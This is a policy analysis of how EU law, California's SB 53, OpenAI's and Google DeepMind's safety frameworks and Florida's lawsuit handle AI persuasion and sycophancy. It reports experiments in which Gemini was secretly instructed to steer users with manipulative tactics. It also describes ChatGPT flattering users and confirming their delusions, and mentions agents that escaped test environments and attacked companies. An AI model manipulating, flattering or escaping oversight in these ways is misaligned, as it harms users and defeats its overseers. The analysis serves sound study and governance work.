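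| Rises with the model's reach | Yes, and it reverses the result above 3.75 million voting users | Yes, in proportion to the number of users |
| Can materialise rapidly | Yes, if voters ask while filling in their ballots | Yes, because an update can reach everyone in a day or two |
| Can set off other risks | Possibly, depending on what the measure would have done | Possibly, if users act on delusions about other people |
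| Is hard to reverse | Yes, because the result stands after opinions fade | Yes, for users who die or suffer lasting injury |
| Lets a few actors cause disproportionate harm | Yes, one company | Yes, one update |

The second row has no counterpart in SB 53. The code separately names the number of end users as a source of risk, including people who use the model through another company's product. A developer could not reasonably judge a model safe for a research group of a hundred people and apply that conclusion to a service with a hundred million users.

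In the fifth row, persuasion could have lasting effects even if it fades, as sceptics say it does. If the assistant changes 2% of votes for one week, and the election falls in that week, the effect on the law may last for years.

### One model from scenario to incident report

Suppose the company in the ballot example has signed the code and is preparing a new model for its assistant. It first has to write scenarios in which manipulation might occur. In one, a campaign uses the model to send text messages to ten million voters. In another, post-training gives the model an unintended slant, and voters ask it about the measure. The company would need to test how well the model persuades when instructed to for the first scenario, and which way its answers slant without such instructions for the second.

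The code of practice (Samwald et al.) requires "appropriate" scenarios but lets the company decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. This has proved difficult. At a meeting on 27 March 2026, more than eight months after the code appeared, a taskforce of its signatories was still discussing how to make manipulation scenarios concrete. These scenarios are harder to write than ones about biological weapons, where the harm is obvious. Someone writing a scenario about an election, for example, has to specify who is influencing whom, how people would otherwise have voted, and when a changed vote counts as harm.

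The company then evaluates the model with methods that must be at least state of the art. The code's examples include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments with human participants. For the campaign scenario, the company could repeat the British experiments and might find, for example, that conversations with the new model move opinion by 9 points out of 100. For the second scenario, it could put hundreds of neutral questions about ballot measures to the model and have supporters of both sides rate the answers. The company must also estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, but the estimate can be as rough as "moderate".

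Next, for each of the four listed risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It might set three tiers, at below 5 points, 5 to 10 points, and above 10. The new model, at 9 points, falls in the middle tier. The company must also apply a safety margin for errors, such as testers failing to draw out the model's full ability. If such errors could hide 2 points, the model's true score might be 11, so a cautious company would place it in the top tier.

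If the top tier is unacceptable under the company's framework without further safeguards, the company must hold the model back or restrict its release, add mitigations and repeat the assessment. For example, it could train the model to refuse to write covert campaign messages, or to give the main arguments on both sides when someone asks about a ballot. This rule is stronger than SB 53's duty to publish a plan and follow it, because signatories to the code commit to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

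By the time it releases a model, the company normally gives the AI Office a report containing its justification for the release, its test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the system prompt. It must update the report if it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, and the code lists further post-training as one such reason. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

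This is better suited than SB 53 to an update like OpenAI's in April 2025, because SB 53 lets each company define what counts as a substantial modification. But it might still have failed, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and could have said it had no grounds to reopen an assessment.

After release, the company must monitor the model's effects and give enough independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators could measure the model's slant and persuasiveness and publish their results without the company's permission, though the company can delay publication for up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. They would not necessarily see what real users ask the model.

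If the company learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to a death, it must send an initial report within 10 days. It has 15 days for serious harm to physical or mental health. In the flattery example, one death in one conversation is enough to require a report, and several similar cases close together can go into the same report. Whether the *update* misled a particular user matters less, because the code concerns the model's involvement, and the assistant had confirmed the beliefs of all 60,000 users.

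In the ballot example, the company must assess the danger in advance, but it has no clear duty to report an incident if the harm occurs, however many votes change. The nearest category of reportable incident is a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, and true answers to voters' questions probably don't breach any.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The code covers models, whereas the Digital Services Act covers the services through which people use them. The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* notes that ChatGPT is the first AI assistant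 in this category.

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. It must assess and mitigate the service's systemic risks, which under this law include negative effects on civic discourse, elections, public health, and users' physical and mental well-being. Independent auditors must check the assessment every year, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The ballot example falls under elections and the flattery example under health and well-being. Neither category requires a false statement, and the company must look for these risks before anyone complains.

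The designation is based on ChatGPT's web search feature, which 159.1 million people in the EU use. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that much of what people do with ChatGPT involves no search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess, but consider the question open. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable".

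This could produce an odd result in the ballot example. The company's duties clearly cover an answer the assistant gives after searching the web for the measure and picking articles from one side, but they cover the same answer given from memory only on the wider reading. Much of the harm in the flattery example would also be covered only on that reading, because someone who confides a delusion to a chatbot is not usually asking it to search for anything.

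The threshold of 45 million users also fits the ballot example poorly, because the slanted assistant can reverse the result with less than a tenth of that number. A chatbot that every adult in Denmark used could dominate a Danish referendum without reaching the threshold. The threshold is based on a service's users across the whole EU, while elections and referendums mostly take place within one country.

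Access to data may be the most useful part of the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that vetted researchers can request a designated service's data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for data on how often people seek advice on an election and which sources ChatGPT shows them. That would begin to fill the largest gap in the evidence on persuasion, which is what deployed assistants tell voters. But records of private conversations would raise serious privacy problems, and researchers without vetting have a right only to publicly accessible data.

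### Who has signed, and what the Commission has enforced

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the full code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list.

The code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act binds every developer of a model with systemic risk, and those who do not sign the code must show in some other way that they comply. By refusing to sign, a company does avoid accepting the code's classification of manipulation as a systemic risk. Meta, for example, could dispute that its models pose such a risk. This would be difficult to defend, since the Act's recitals mention negative effects on democratic processes, but the AI Office would have to argue the point.

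The AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office began by requesting information from providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Some concerned security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq, which gives the date as 29 August.

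On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that requests for information always come first and that investigations may follow. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports her earlier statement that the risks were for now mainly in cybersecurity.

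None of the questions the Commission has described publicly was specifically about manipulation. Its priorities are understandable after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies. The questions about monitoring could still help, because a company that has to explain how it tracks its models' effects may have to say whether it tracks effects on beliefs.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An employee who discovers that an assistant's political answers are slanted could report it there as a possible systemic risk, whereas SB 53 would not protect such a report.

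Staffing may limit how much the AI Office can do with such reports. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 in all to carry out the Act. They also asked for regular reviews of the code, for instance every two years. They had drafted the chapter for only about 5 to 15 developers, and warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the compute threshold. They therefore proposed concentrating on risks specific to the most capable models. This would make the workload manageable but exclude small models trained to be persuasive.

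### The risks that signatories may leave out

Other critics complain that the code protects democracy too narrowly. Signatories must always assess four risks. They must also consider a longer list of examples, which includes risks to democratic processes, freedom of expression, public mental health and non-discrimination, as well as the concentration of power. But a signatory needs to analyse one of these fully only if it concludes that its own model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

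An AI assistant that favours no party could still gradually replace local newspapers, until nobody reports on the town council. This is probably not harmful manipulation, because nobody has strategically distorted anyone's beliefs. The developer could list it as a possible risk, decide that it is not systemic, and do nothing further. The Digital Services Act is better here, because it explicitly requires designated services to assess effects on media pluralism.

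One argument for the short list is that a code demanding full tests for every harm to democracy would produce many superficial assessments. Researchers can test by experiment whether a chatbot changes votes, but they can hardly do the same for whether it weakens public debate over ten years. Regulators would also have to take positions on what healthy public debate looks like, which many people would rather they didn't.

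This defence works less well for flattery. Cheng and colleagues have measured its effects in experiments, companies can count cases in their own data, and recognising that confirming a delusion is harmful requires no theory of democracy. If sycophancy is not "strategic", it belongs under public mental health, which is on the list that leaves the decision to the developer. The Commission is planning separate EU rules on addictive design, which might cover part of the problem.

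### Who sets the tiers

The code largely avoids what Smuha calls the threshold problem, because it doesn't rely on a voter with a tiny stake to bring a case and it requires the developer to act before anyone has suffered a loss. But the developer still makes the initial decision about how much influence is too much.

Which models fall in the top tier depends heavily on where the developer sets the threshold. Based on the results of the 2025 British experiments, a top tier that begins at 9 points would include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Starting it at 10 would exclude Grok-3, and starting it at 12 would exclude all three. The developer must justify its choice to the AI Office, but the code contains no figure to compare it with.

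Tiers can also ignore the number of users, although the code treats reach as a reason for concern. Developers must base tiers on a model's capabilities and may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. If a developer uses only capabilities, a model that moves opinion by 9 points falls in the same tier whether a thousand or ten million voters consult it. The developer could add a limit on the expected change in an election's margin, but the code doesn't require one. If the limit were 10,000 votes, an assistant with the ballot example's effect of 4 votes per 100 would reach it once 250,000 voters asked about the ballot measure.

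The code may also set a lenient standard by letting developers compare new models with older ones. It relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, including the duty to give outside evaluators access to assess the risk in question. A model on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference if the developer knows enough about it and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. GPT-4o, the most persuasive of the three models above, was on the market by then, so OpenAI could try to use it as the reference for an equally persuasive newer model. To object, the AI Office would have to explain why it considered GPT-4o's risks unacceptable.

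Competition could raise the limits further. Some companies' frameworks contain clauses that let them change their safety approach if a rival releases a riskier model, on the reasoning that their own model would then add little danger. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the signatories' taskforce discussed these clauses on 17 July 2026, and that the AI Office wanted companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances, with safeguards. The reasoning is especially weak for persuasion, because a slanted assistant influences its own company's users. If two companies each had ten million different users, the second company's slanted assistant would add as much influence as the first's.

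The AI Office can reject a developer's tier if it finds it too lenient. It sees the full framework and the unredacted test results, and it can run its own evaluation. A vague standard with an active regulator may work better than a fixed number, which would be out of date within a year and which companies could train their models to stay just below. The public sees less, because signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Outsiders in Europe may be unable to tell whether a company set its limit for manipulation at 9 points, at 12, or in a unit that can't be compared with either. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish the framework itself.

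The AI Office could reduce this discretion by issuing guidance that sets a common measure of persuasion and a threshold for the top tier. The experts who drafted the chapter wanted the Office to supplement the code with ongoing guidance. Without a common measure, two signatories can test equally persuasive models and both follow the code, even if one withholds its model and the other releases it.

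## How OpenAI and Google treat persuasion in their safety frameworks

OpenAI and Google have both signed the EU code, which requires them to assess harmful manipulation but largely lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. Each company also has a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities it looks for and the steps it will take if a model has them. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own that September.

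### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, graded models on persuasion from low to critical. A critical grade meant that a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has only three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research).

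OpenAI tests for tracked capabilities before each major release. If a model reaches the "high" level in any of them, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. At the "critical" level, it needs safeguards even during development. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the results, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Once persuasion was no longer a tracked capability, the framework did not require OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model was, or to hold back a very persuasive one.

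According to OpenAI's announcement of the change, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now deals with persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. OpenAI also restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools and investigates misuse such as influence operations. The framework adds that OpenAI studies its models' persuasive and emotional effects and supports technical standards and state legislation on labelling AI-generated content. Such labels help people recognise fake photographs but do little for someone who already knows she is talking to a chatbot.

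OpenAI could have made persuasion a "research category", which the new framework uses for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet qualify for tracking. For these, the company commits to working out how the harm could happen, developing better tests and publishing summaries where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into this group, but not persuasion.

The framework still covers some persuasion as a means to other harms. Its research category for long-range autonomy includes "social engineering", or tricking people into giving access or information, and another research category covers models that deceive their overseers. Like SB 53, the framework covers a model that tricks an employee into revealing a password but not one that persuades voters to reject a ballot measure.

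### Does persuasion fail OpenAI's criteria?

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. Its stated reason for excluding persuasion refers to its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework does not go through the other criteria for persuasion, but one can apply them:

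| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably, though the path runs through many people's decisions |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Only partly, because tests measure changes of opinion |
| Severe | A plausible scenario that ends in severe harm | Possibly, for a very widely used model |
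| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale or cost | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Usually not, with exceptions |

OpenAI's severity threshold is far higher than California's. In the flattery example, one in five of the 10,000 extra people would have to die or suffer grave injury to produce 2,000 casualties, which is hard to believe. But at 800 million weekly users, the same rate gives 80,000 extra people, and one in 40 of them would be enough. OpenAI's definition also has no single-incident rule, so it allows the company to add up casualties across conversations.

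Whether persuasion is "net new" depends on how one describes the outcome. Campaigns were already winning close votes in 2021. But nine-minute conversations with 10 million voters would take 1.5 million hours, a year's work for 750 full-time canvassers, and a chatbot can hold them for a tiny fraction of what the canvassers would cost. The criterion explicitly allows for differences in scale and cost, so persuasion arguably meets it.

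The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is probably the best reason to exclude persuasion. Opinions usually change slowly and can change back, and a company can withdraw an update that makes its model flatter users. The exceptions are election results, which are hard to undo, and injuries that happen before anyone notices the problem.

The framework is not completely consistent about indirect harm, either. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because faster AI research could bring new risks before anyone is ready for them, so self-improvement is also several steps removed from causing thousands of deaths. It differs from persuasion in magnitude, since OpenAI thinks it could weaken human control of AI altogether. That can justify prioritizing self-improvement, but it doesn't explain why persuasion is missing even from the list of research subjects.

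### Google's harmful manipulation level

Google DeepMind (2025) announced its new category in September, five months after OpenAI's change. The company told Axios that it was tracking the capability with a new set of tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Google's framework is built mainly around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In the current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of interactions with the model and must reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a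 world without generative AI.

Before publicly releasing a model that reaches the level, Google has to develop and test safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also consider how well it protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because someone who steals them can remove the safeguards. Google recommends the same protection for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks. It argues against stronger protection because the harm from manipulation arrives more slowly and society can defend itself.

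Google and OpenAI therefore seem to agree that persuasion usually does its damage gradually. OpenAI treats slow, reversible harm as a reason not to track a capability at all, while Google treats it as a reason to limit spending on security once a model has the capability.

Google's commitment is also tentative. Google calls the manipulation level in its framework "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. The level falls under misuse, which Google defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm, so it does not fit a case in which a company's own training makes an assistant slanted or flattering. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google concluded that the model had not reached the level.

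### DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind that assessment in detail. They ran nine experiments, one each on public policy, finance and health in the United States (3,749 participants), the United Kingdom (3,590) and India (2,762).

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and then learned more about the subject in one of three ways:

- *Information cards.* About a third of them read cards that favoured one side, without talking to an AI.
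- *Explicit steering.* Another third chatted with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five rounds. The model had secret instructions to promote one side and to use particular manipulative tactics.
- *Non-explicit steering.* The rest chatted with the same model, which again had a secret goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its instructions told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

The researchers then measured opinions again and gave participants a chance to act on them. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus payment to a campaigning group. In the financial experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, and could then ask for an adviser and stake a bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask to consult a health adviser and exchange their bonus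 for a trial supply. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change in belief. Someone who moved from 60 to 90 had strengthened her belief, and someone who crossed the midpoint to the side the model or cards favoured had flipped. Combining the three countries, they found the following differences:

| Domain | Beliefs | Actions |
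|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the AI changed more beliefs than the cards did, with no significant difference between the versions | More people signed the petition, but donations did not differ significantly |
| Finance | Both versions beat the cards, and explicit steering strengthened the most beliefs | More people staked their bonus, but requests for an adviser did not differ significantly |
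| Health | Explicit steering flipped the most beliefs, while non-explicit steering strengthened fewer than the cards did | No significant differences |

The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where participants also found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Gemini's safety training on medical subjects may have made its responses duller. Alternatively, the health cards may have been unusually persuasive. They contained supposed reviews from a focus group, while the financial cards gave analysts' views and the policy cards summarised search results.

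Results varied just as much between countries. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or Britain in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas the American and British results were mostly similar. On public policy and health, the Indian participants were more likely to act, with or without money at stake, although fewer had strengthened their beliefs. A company might therefore conclude that its model had less influence in India if it tested only opinions, and more if it tested only actions. These comparisons measure how often people changed their minds or acted, not how much the AI added to the effect of the cards, so they don't establish that Indians are more or less vulnerable to AI in particular.

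### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

To measure manipulation itself, the researchers looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and "othering and maligning" (turning the user against another group). They used a language model to count the tactics, after checking its ratings against several thousand human ratings. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

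The model was manipulative in about one in eleven replies without being told to be, and more than three times as often when instructed. But on public policy, the extra manipulation made no significant difference to beliefs or actions.

Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to change the participant's mind, while those in which it maligned others or raised doubts about the participant's surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the large number of comparisons. Cause and effect might also be reversed, since the model may have used guilt mainly when participants were already resisting its arguments.

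The lack of a clear link between tactics and results makes a threshold hard to set. Imagine that a company tests two models on the same ballot question:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative tactic | 30% | 5% |
| Users who change sides | 8 in 100 | 12 in 100 |

Model A is more dangerous if the company counts tactics, but Model B is more dangerous if it counts changed minds. A threshold based on tactics is also weak because a company can train a model to stop using the eight listed tactics without making it less influential. The counting program may also flag legitimate remarks. For example, a warning that a policy will close the local hospital appeals to fear but may be true.

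A threshold based on how many people change their minds has the opposite problem, because it includes people whom the model convinced with good evidence. The models that explain things best might therefore be the first to cross it.

Subtracting the results under non-explicit steering from those under explicit steering would not isolate the effect of manipulation, because under non-explicit steering the model still had a hidden goal and sometimes manipulated people without being instructed to. On public policy, the subtraction would leave no significant effect on any measure, so Gemini 3 Pro would seem to have almost no capability for manipulation there, even though it changed many people's minds. A better comparison would be with a model that states its aim openly and uses none of the manipulative tactics.

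### Choosing a baseline and a test

Even with an agreed definition, the result depends on what the researchers compare the AI with. The study reports its main results as odds ratios. Suppose 40 of every 100 people who talk to a model flip, compared with 20 of every 100 who read the cards. The odds are 40 to 60 with the model and 20 to 80 with the cards, which gives a ratio of about 2.7. If better-written cards had flipped 35 people, the ratio would fall to about 1.2, even though the model still flipped 40. A company could therefore make its model look safer by writing more persuasive cards.

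Akbulut and colleagues report that results in one domain don't predict those in another, and recommend testing in each high-stakes area where people are likely to use a model. A general-purpose assistant would need testing in many such areas. Their experiments did not include companionship, romance or mental health, where flattery probably does the most damage. They also did not test the model as a tool for writing propaganda, one of the more obvious ways a threat actor could misuse it.

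Experiments of this size also take far longer than automated tests, which matters to a company that updates its models often. Akbulut and colleagues list several automated alternatives, including DarkBench, which tests for sycophancy and for attempts to keep users talking, and PersuSafety, which tests whether a model refuses unethical persuasion tasks. A company can run such tests on every update and compare the scores. But because the tests involve no real people, they cannot measure influence. Simulated users don't fully solve this, because models may treat them differently from real people. In the DeepMind study, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones.

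For now, a sensible company would use automated tests to notice when a model's behaviour changes and human experiments to find out whether the change matters. Neither method identifies a natural point at which persuasion becomes too dangerous. For weapons, evaluators can look for a recognisable event, such as a novice succeeding at a step that used to need an expert. Persuasiveness increases gradually, from that of a leaflet to that of a good canvasser and beyond, and setting a limit partly means deciding how much influence a company should have.

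### What changed in 2026

Google updated its framework on 17 April 2026 and kept the manipulation level, still marked as exploratory. The main change was a second, lower kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level", for risks that are significant but not severe. Google set such levels for weapons and for the risk that a model undermines human control, but not for manipulation. That is a missed opportunity, because a lower threshold would suit influence that does moderate harm to many people. Google has left open the possibility of adding more of these levels.

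The outside analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the lower thresholds but calls the governance section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on the company's own judgement. That reliance matters more for manipulation than for most other risks, because so much depends on how Google interprets words such as "substantially" and "severe".

OpenAI partly reversed its position, apparently because the law required it to. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU code and includes harmful manipulation as one of four risks. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework, which leaves persuasion out, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

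The new document names manipulation as a risk but gives little detail about it. It sets out three tiers of increasing danger, with examples, for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but manipulation gets only a paragraph that describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but writes that it is still in the early stages of developing a way to assess manipulation. It believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

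The EU code requires measurable tiers for all four risks, so OpenAI's exploratory approach appears to fall short. The published document is only a summary, and OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail. But it would be odd for OpenAI to call its approach exploratory in public while applying precise tiers in private.

OpenAI's definition is also narrower than the code's. The code covers the strategic distortion of "behaviour or beliefs", but OpenAI mentions only behaviour. OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. In each, someone uses the model for a purpose, so the examples don't resemble an assistant whose slant comes from its training.

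In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects the rewrite with Astra, a model that had come close to the critical level for cyberattacks. The changes described in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* are closer monitoring, stronger security and earlier safeguards during training. OpenAI could use the rewrite to restore persuasion, at least as a research category, but the events that prompted it give the company no particular reason to do so.

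### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

An AI safety researcher with no connection to OpenAI defended its decision in Fortune (2025), on condition of anonymity. He said terms of service seemed a sensible way to handle disinformation and other malicious persuasion. He thought persuasion was hard to test before release and more "amorphous" than the risk of helping someone with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

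One can take this defence further. A company can refuse to give instructions for making a pathogen without making its model much worse for everyone else, but it cannot so easily remove the ability to persuade, because a good tutor or doctor needs it too. OpenAI therefore could not tell from a high score on a persuasion test which safeguard to add. An influence operation differs from a health campaign mostly in who runs it, what they hide and how many accounts they control, and a company learns these things by watching how people use the model. Since opinions change slowly, the company may also have time to step in.

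Critics who accept nearly all of this can still object that monitoring works best against customers who break the rules, such as a campaign that runs a thousand fake accounts. It works badly when the influence comes from the company's own model, because there is no suspicious account to find. OpenAI's monitoring did not prevent the flattering GPT-4o update, which went out to all users about ten days after the company published its new framework. Companies also don't always have time to step in before the influence takes effect, for example when a campaign contacts voters in the last three days before an election.

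The old persuasion category might not have stopped the flattering update either, because it graded a model's ability to change minds, and the update mostly confirmed what people already thought. The case for testing is stronger in the ballot example, which does depend on a model's ability to change minds.

Fortune noted that some Members of the European Parliament had complained of a similar downgrade in a draft of the EU code. The final code, however, put manipulation on the mandatory list.

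The defence is a convincing argument against a fixed threshold that automatically blocks a release, but a much weaker one against measuring persuasion at all. DeepMind's experiments show that a company can measure persuasion and publish the results without claiming to know where the danger begins. The results would also help with monitoring, because a company that knows its new model is twice as persuasive as the old one has a reason to watch political uses more closely. OpenAI says it continues to study persuasion, but its framework does not commit it to testing each new model or publishing the results.

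### The two examples under the companies' rules

Suppose that OpenAI or Google makes the assistants in the two examples:

| Framework | Ballot example | Flattery example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Outside, because persuasion is not tracked and the harm is not severe | Outside, because persuasion is not tracked |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Covered if a campaign causes the slant, doubtful if training does | Doubtful, because nobody is running a campaign |
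| Google's manipulation level | Doubtful, even if a campaign causes the slant | Probably outside, because nobody is misusing the model |

In the ballot example, how OpenAI's rules apply depends mostly on what caused the slant. If a campaign instructs the assistant to favour one side and hides this from voters, the campaign breaks OpenAI's rules on political use, and OpenAI can close its account. If the slant comes from training, OpenAI would have to find the fault in its own product, and neither of its frameworks clearly requires it to look.

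Google would have to decide whether moving 2 voters in 100 is a substantial change. The change sounds small but could look large as an odds ratio. If 1 in 100 voters switches sides after reading a neutral guide, and 3 in 100 do so after talking to the assistant, the odds ratio is about 3. Google would also have to show expected harm on a severe scale, which is difficult when the outcome is a lawful vote.

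An experiment like DeepMind's would be far too small to detect the extra cases in the flattery example.

The company might not run the experiment at all. Google repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model only if the version is significantly more capable and the gain could undermine its earlier safety conclusions. It judges this partly from general performance benchmarks. OpenAI's framework covers small updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Making an assistant more flattering does not make it more capable in either sense, and may leave its benchmark scores unchanged.

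OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy before each launch protects against the flattery example better than anything in the two companies' frameworks. But the promise is not part of either OpenAI framework, so the company's commitment to publish and justify material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework would not cover a decision to weaken the promise.

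## Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and the reach of consumer protection law

OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy is in neither of its frameworks, but breaking the promise could still have legal consequences, because a company that misleads the public about its safety checks may be deceiving its customers. On 1 June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly on such grounds. Florida was the first state to sue them, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The case is still at an early stage, and the next few paragraphs report only allegations.

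### What Florida alleges

Much of the 83-page *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has little to do with persuasion. Florida describes suicides and killings in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged or advised the person involved. The state also accuses OpenAI of collecting young children's data without their parents' consent, and devotes several pages to Altman's reputation for dishonesty.

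The allegations about marketing are the most conventional. OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and its advertisements showed the chatbot helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. Florida faults the advertisements for not mentioning that ChatGPT makes mistakes. It cites a study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors on about 45% of questions about world events.

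Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter people, agree with them and suggest further topics because long conversations produce training data and sell subscriptions. The main example is Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school and began discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him that he was close to a historic discovery and would need a paid subscription to develop it, which he bought at once. It later told him that he had broken modern cryptography and that a security agency was probably watching him. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, examined the conversations and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

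Florida alleges that OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety testing when the model needed months, so that OpenAI could launch it a day before a rival Google model. The state also alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who asked for more time.

OpenAI has described the flattery of April 2025 as an accident of training, while Florida calls it deliberate. Florida may not have to prove that it was deliberate, because its consumer statute allows penalties for "willful" violations, and a violation is willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI could hardly claim to be unaware of the problem after April 2025.

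Some of the evidence is weaker than Florida suggests. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", but "yes" is the right answer to many questions. It also relies on the MIT trial, whose link between heavy use and loneliness is only a correlation. Brooks lives in Canada, so the state cannot win penalties for flattery without evidence about people in Florida.

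### The ten claims

The first four claims rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others come mostly from general liability law:

| Count | Legal claim | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unfair practice | OpenAI offers a dangerous product without proper testing, warnings or age checks, and with features that encourage compulsive use |
| 2 | Unconscionable practice | Users must take or leave OpenAI's terms, for a product whose safety it misrepresents |
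| 3 | Deceptive practice | OpenAI presents ChatGPT as safe, reliable, well tested and human-like |
| 4 | Unfair practice based on children's privacy law | OpenAI collects data from children under 13 without notifying parents or obtaining their consent |
| 5 and 6 | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI and Altman failed to take proper care, and ignored known dangers |
| 7 | Defective design | ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and its dangers outweigh its benefits |
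| 8 | Failure to warn | OpenAI did not warn users about self-harm, violence, addiction or cognitive decline |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI claims that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers when it is not |
| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT endangers health and safety across Florida |

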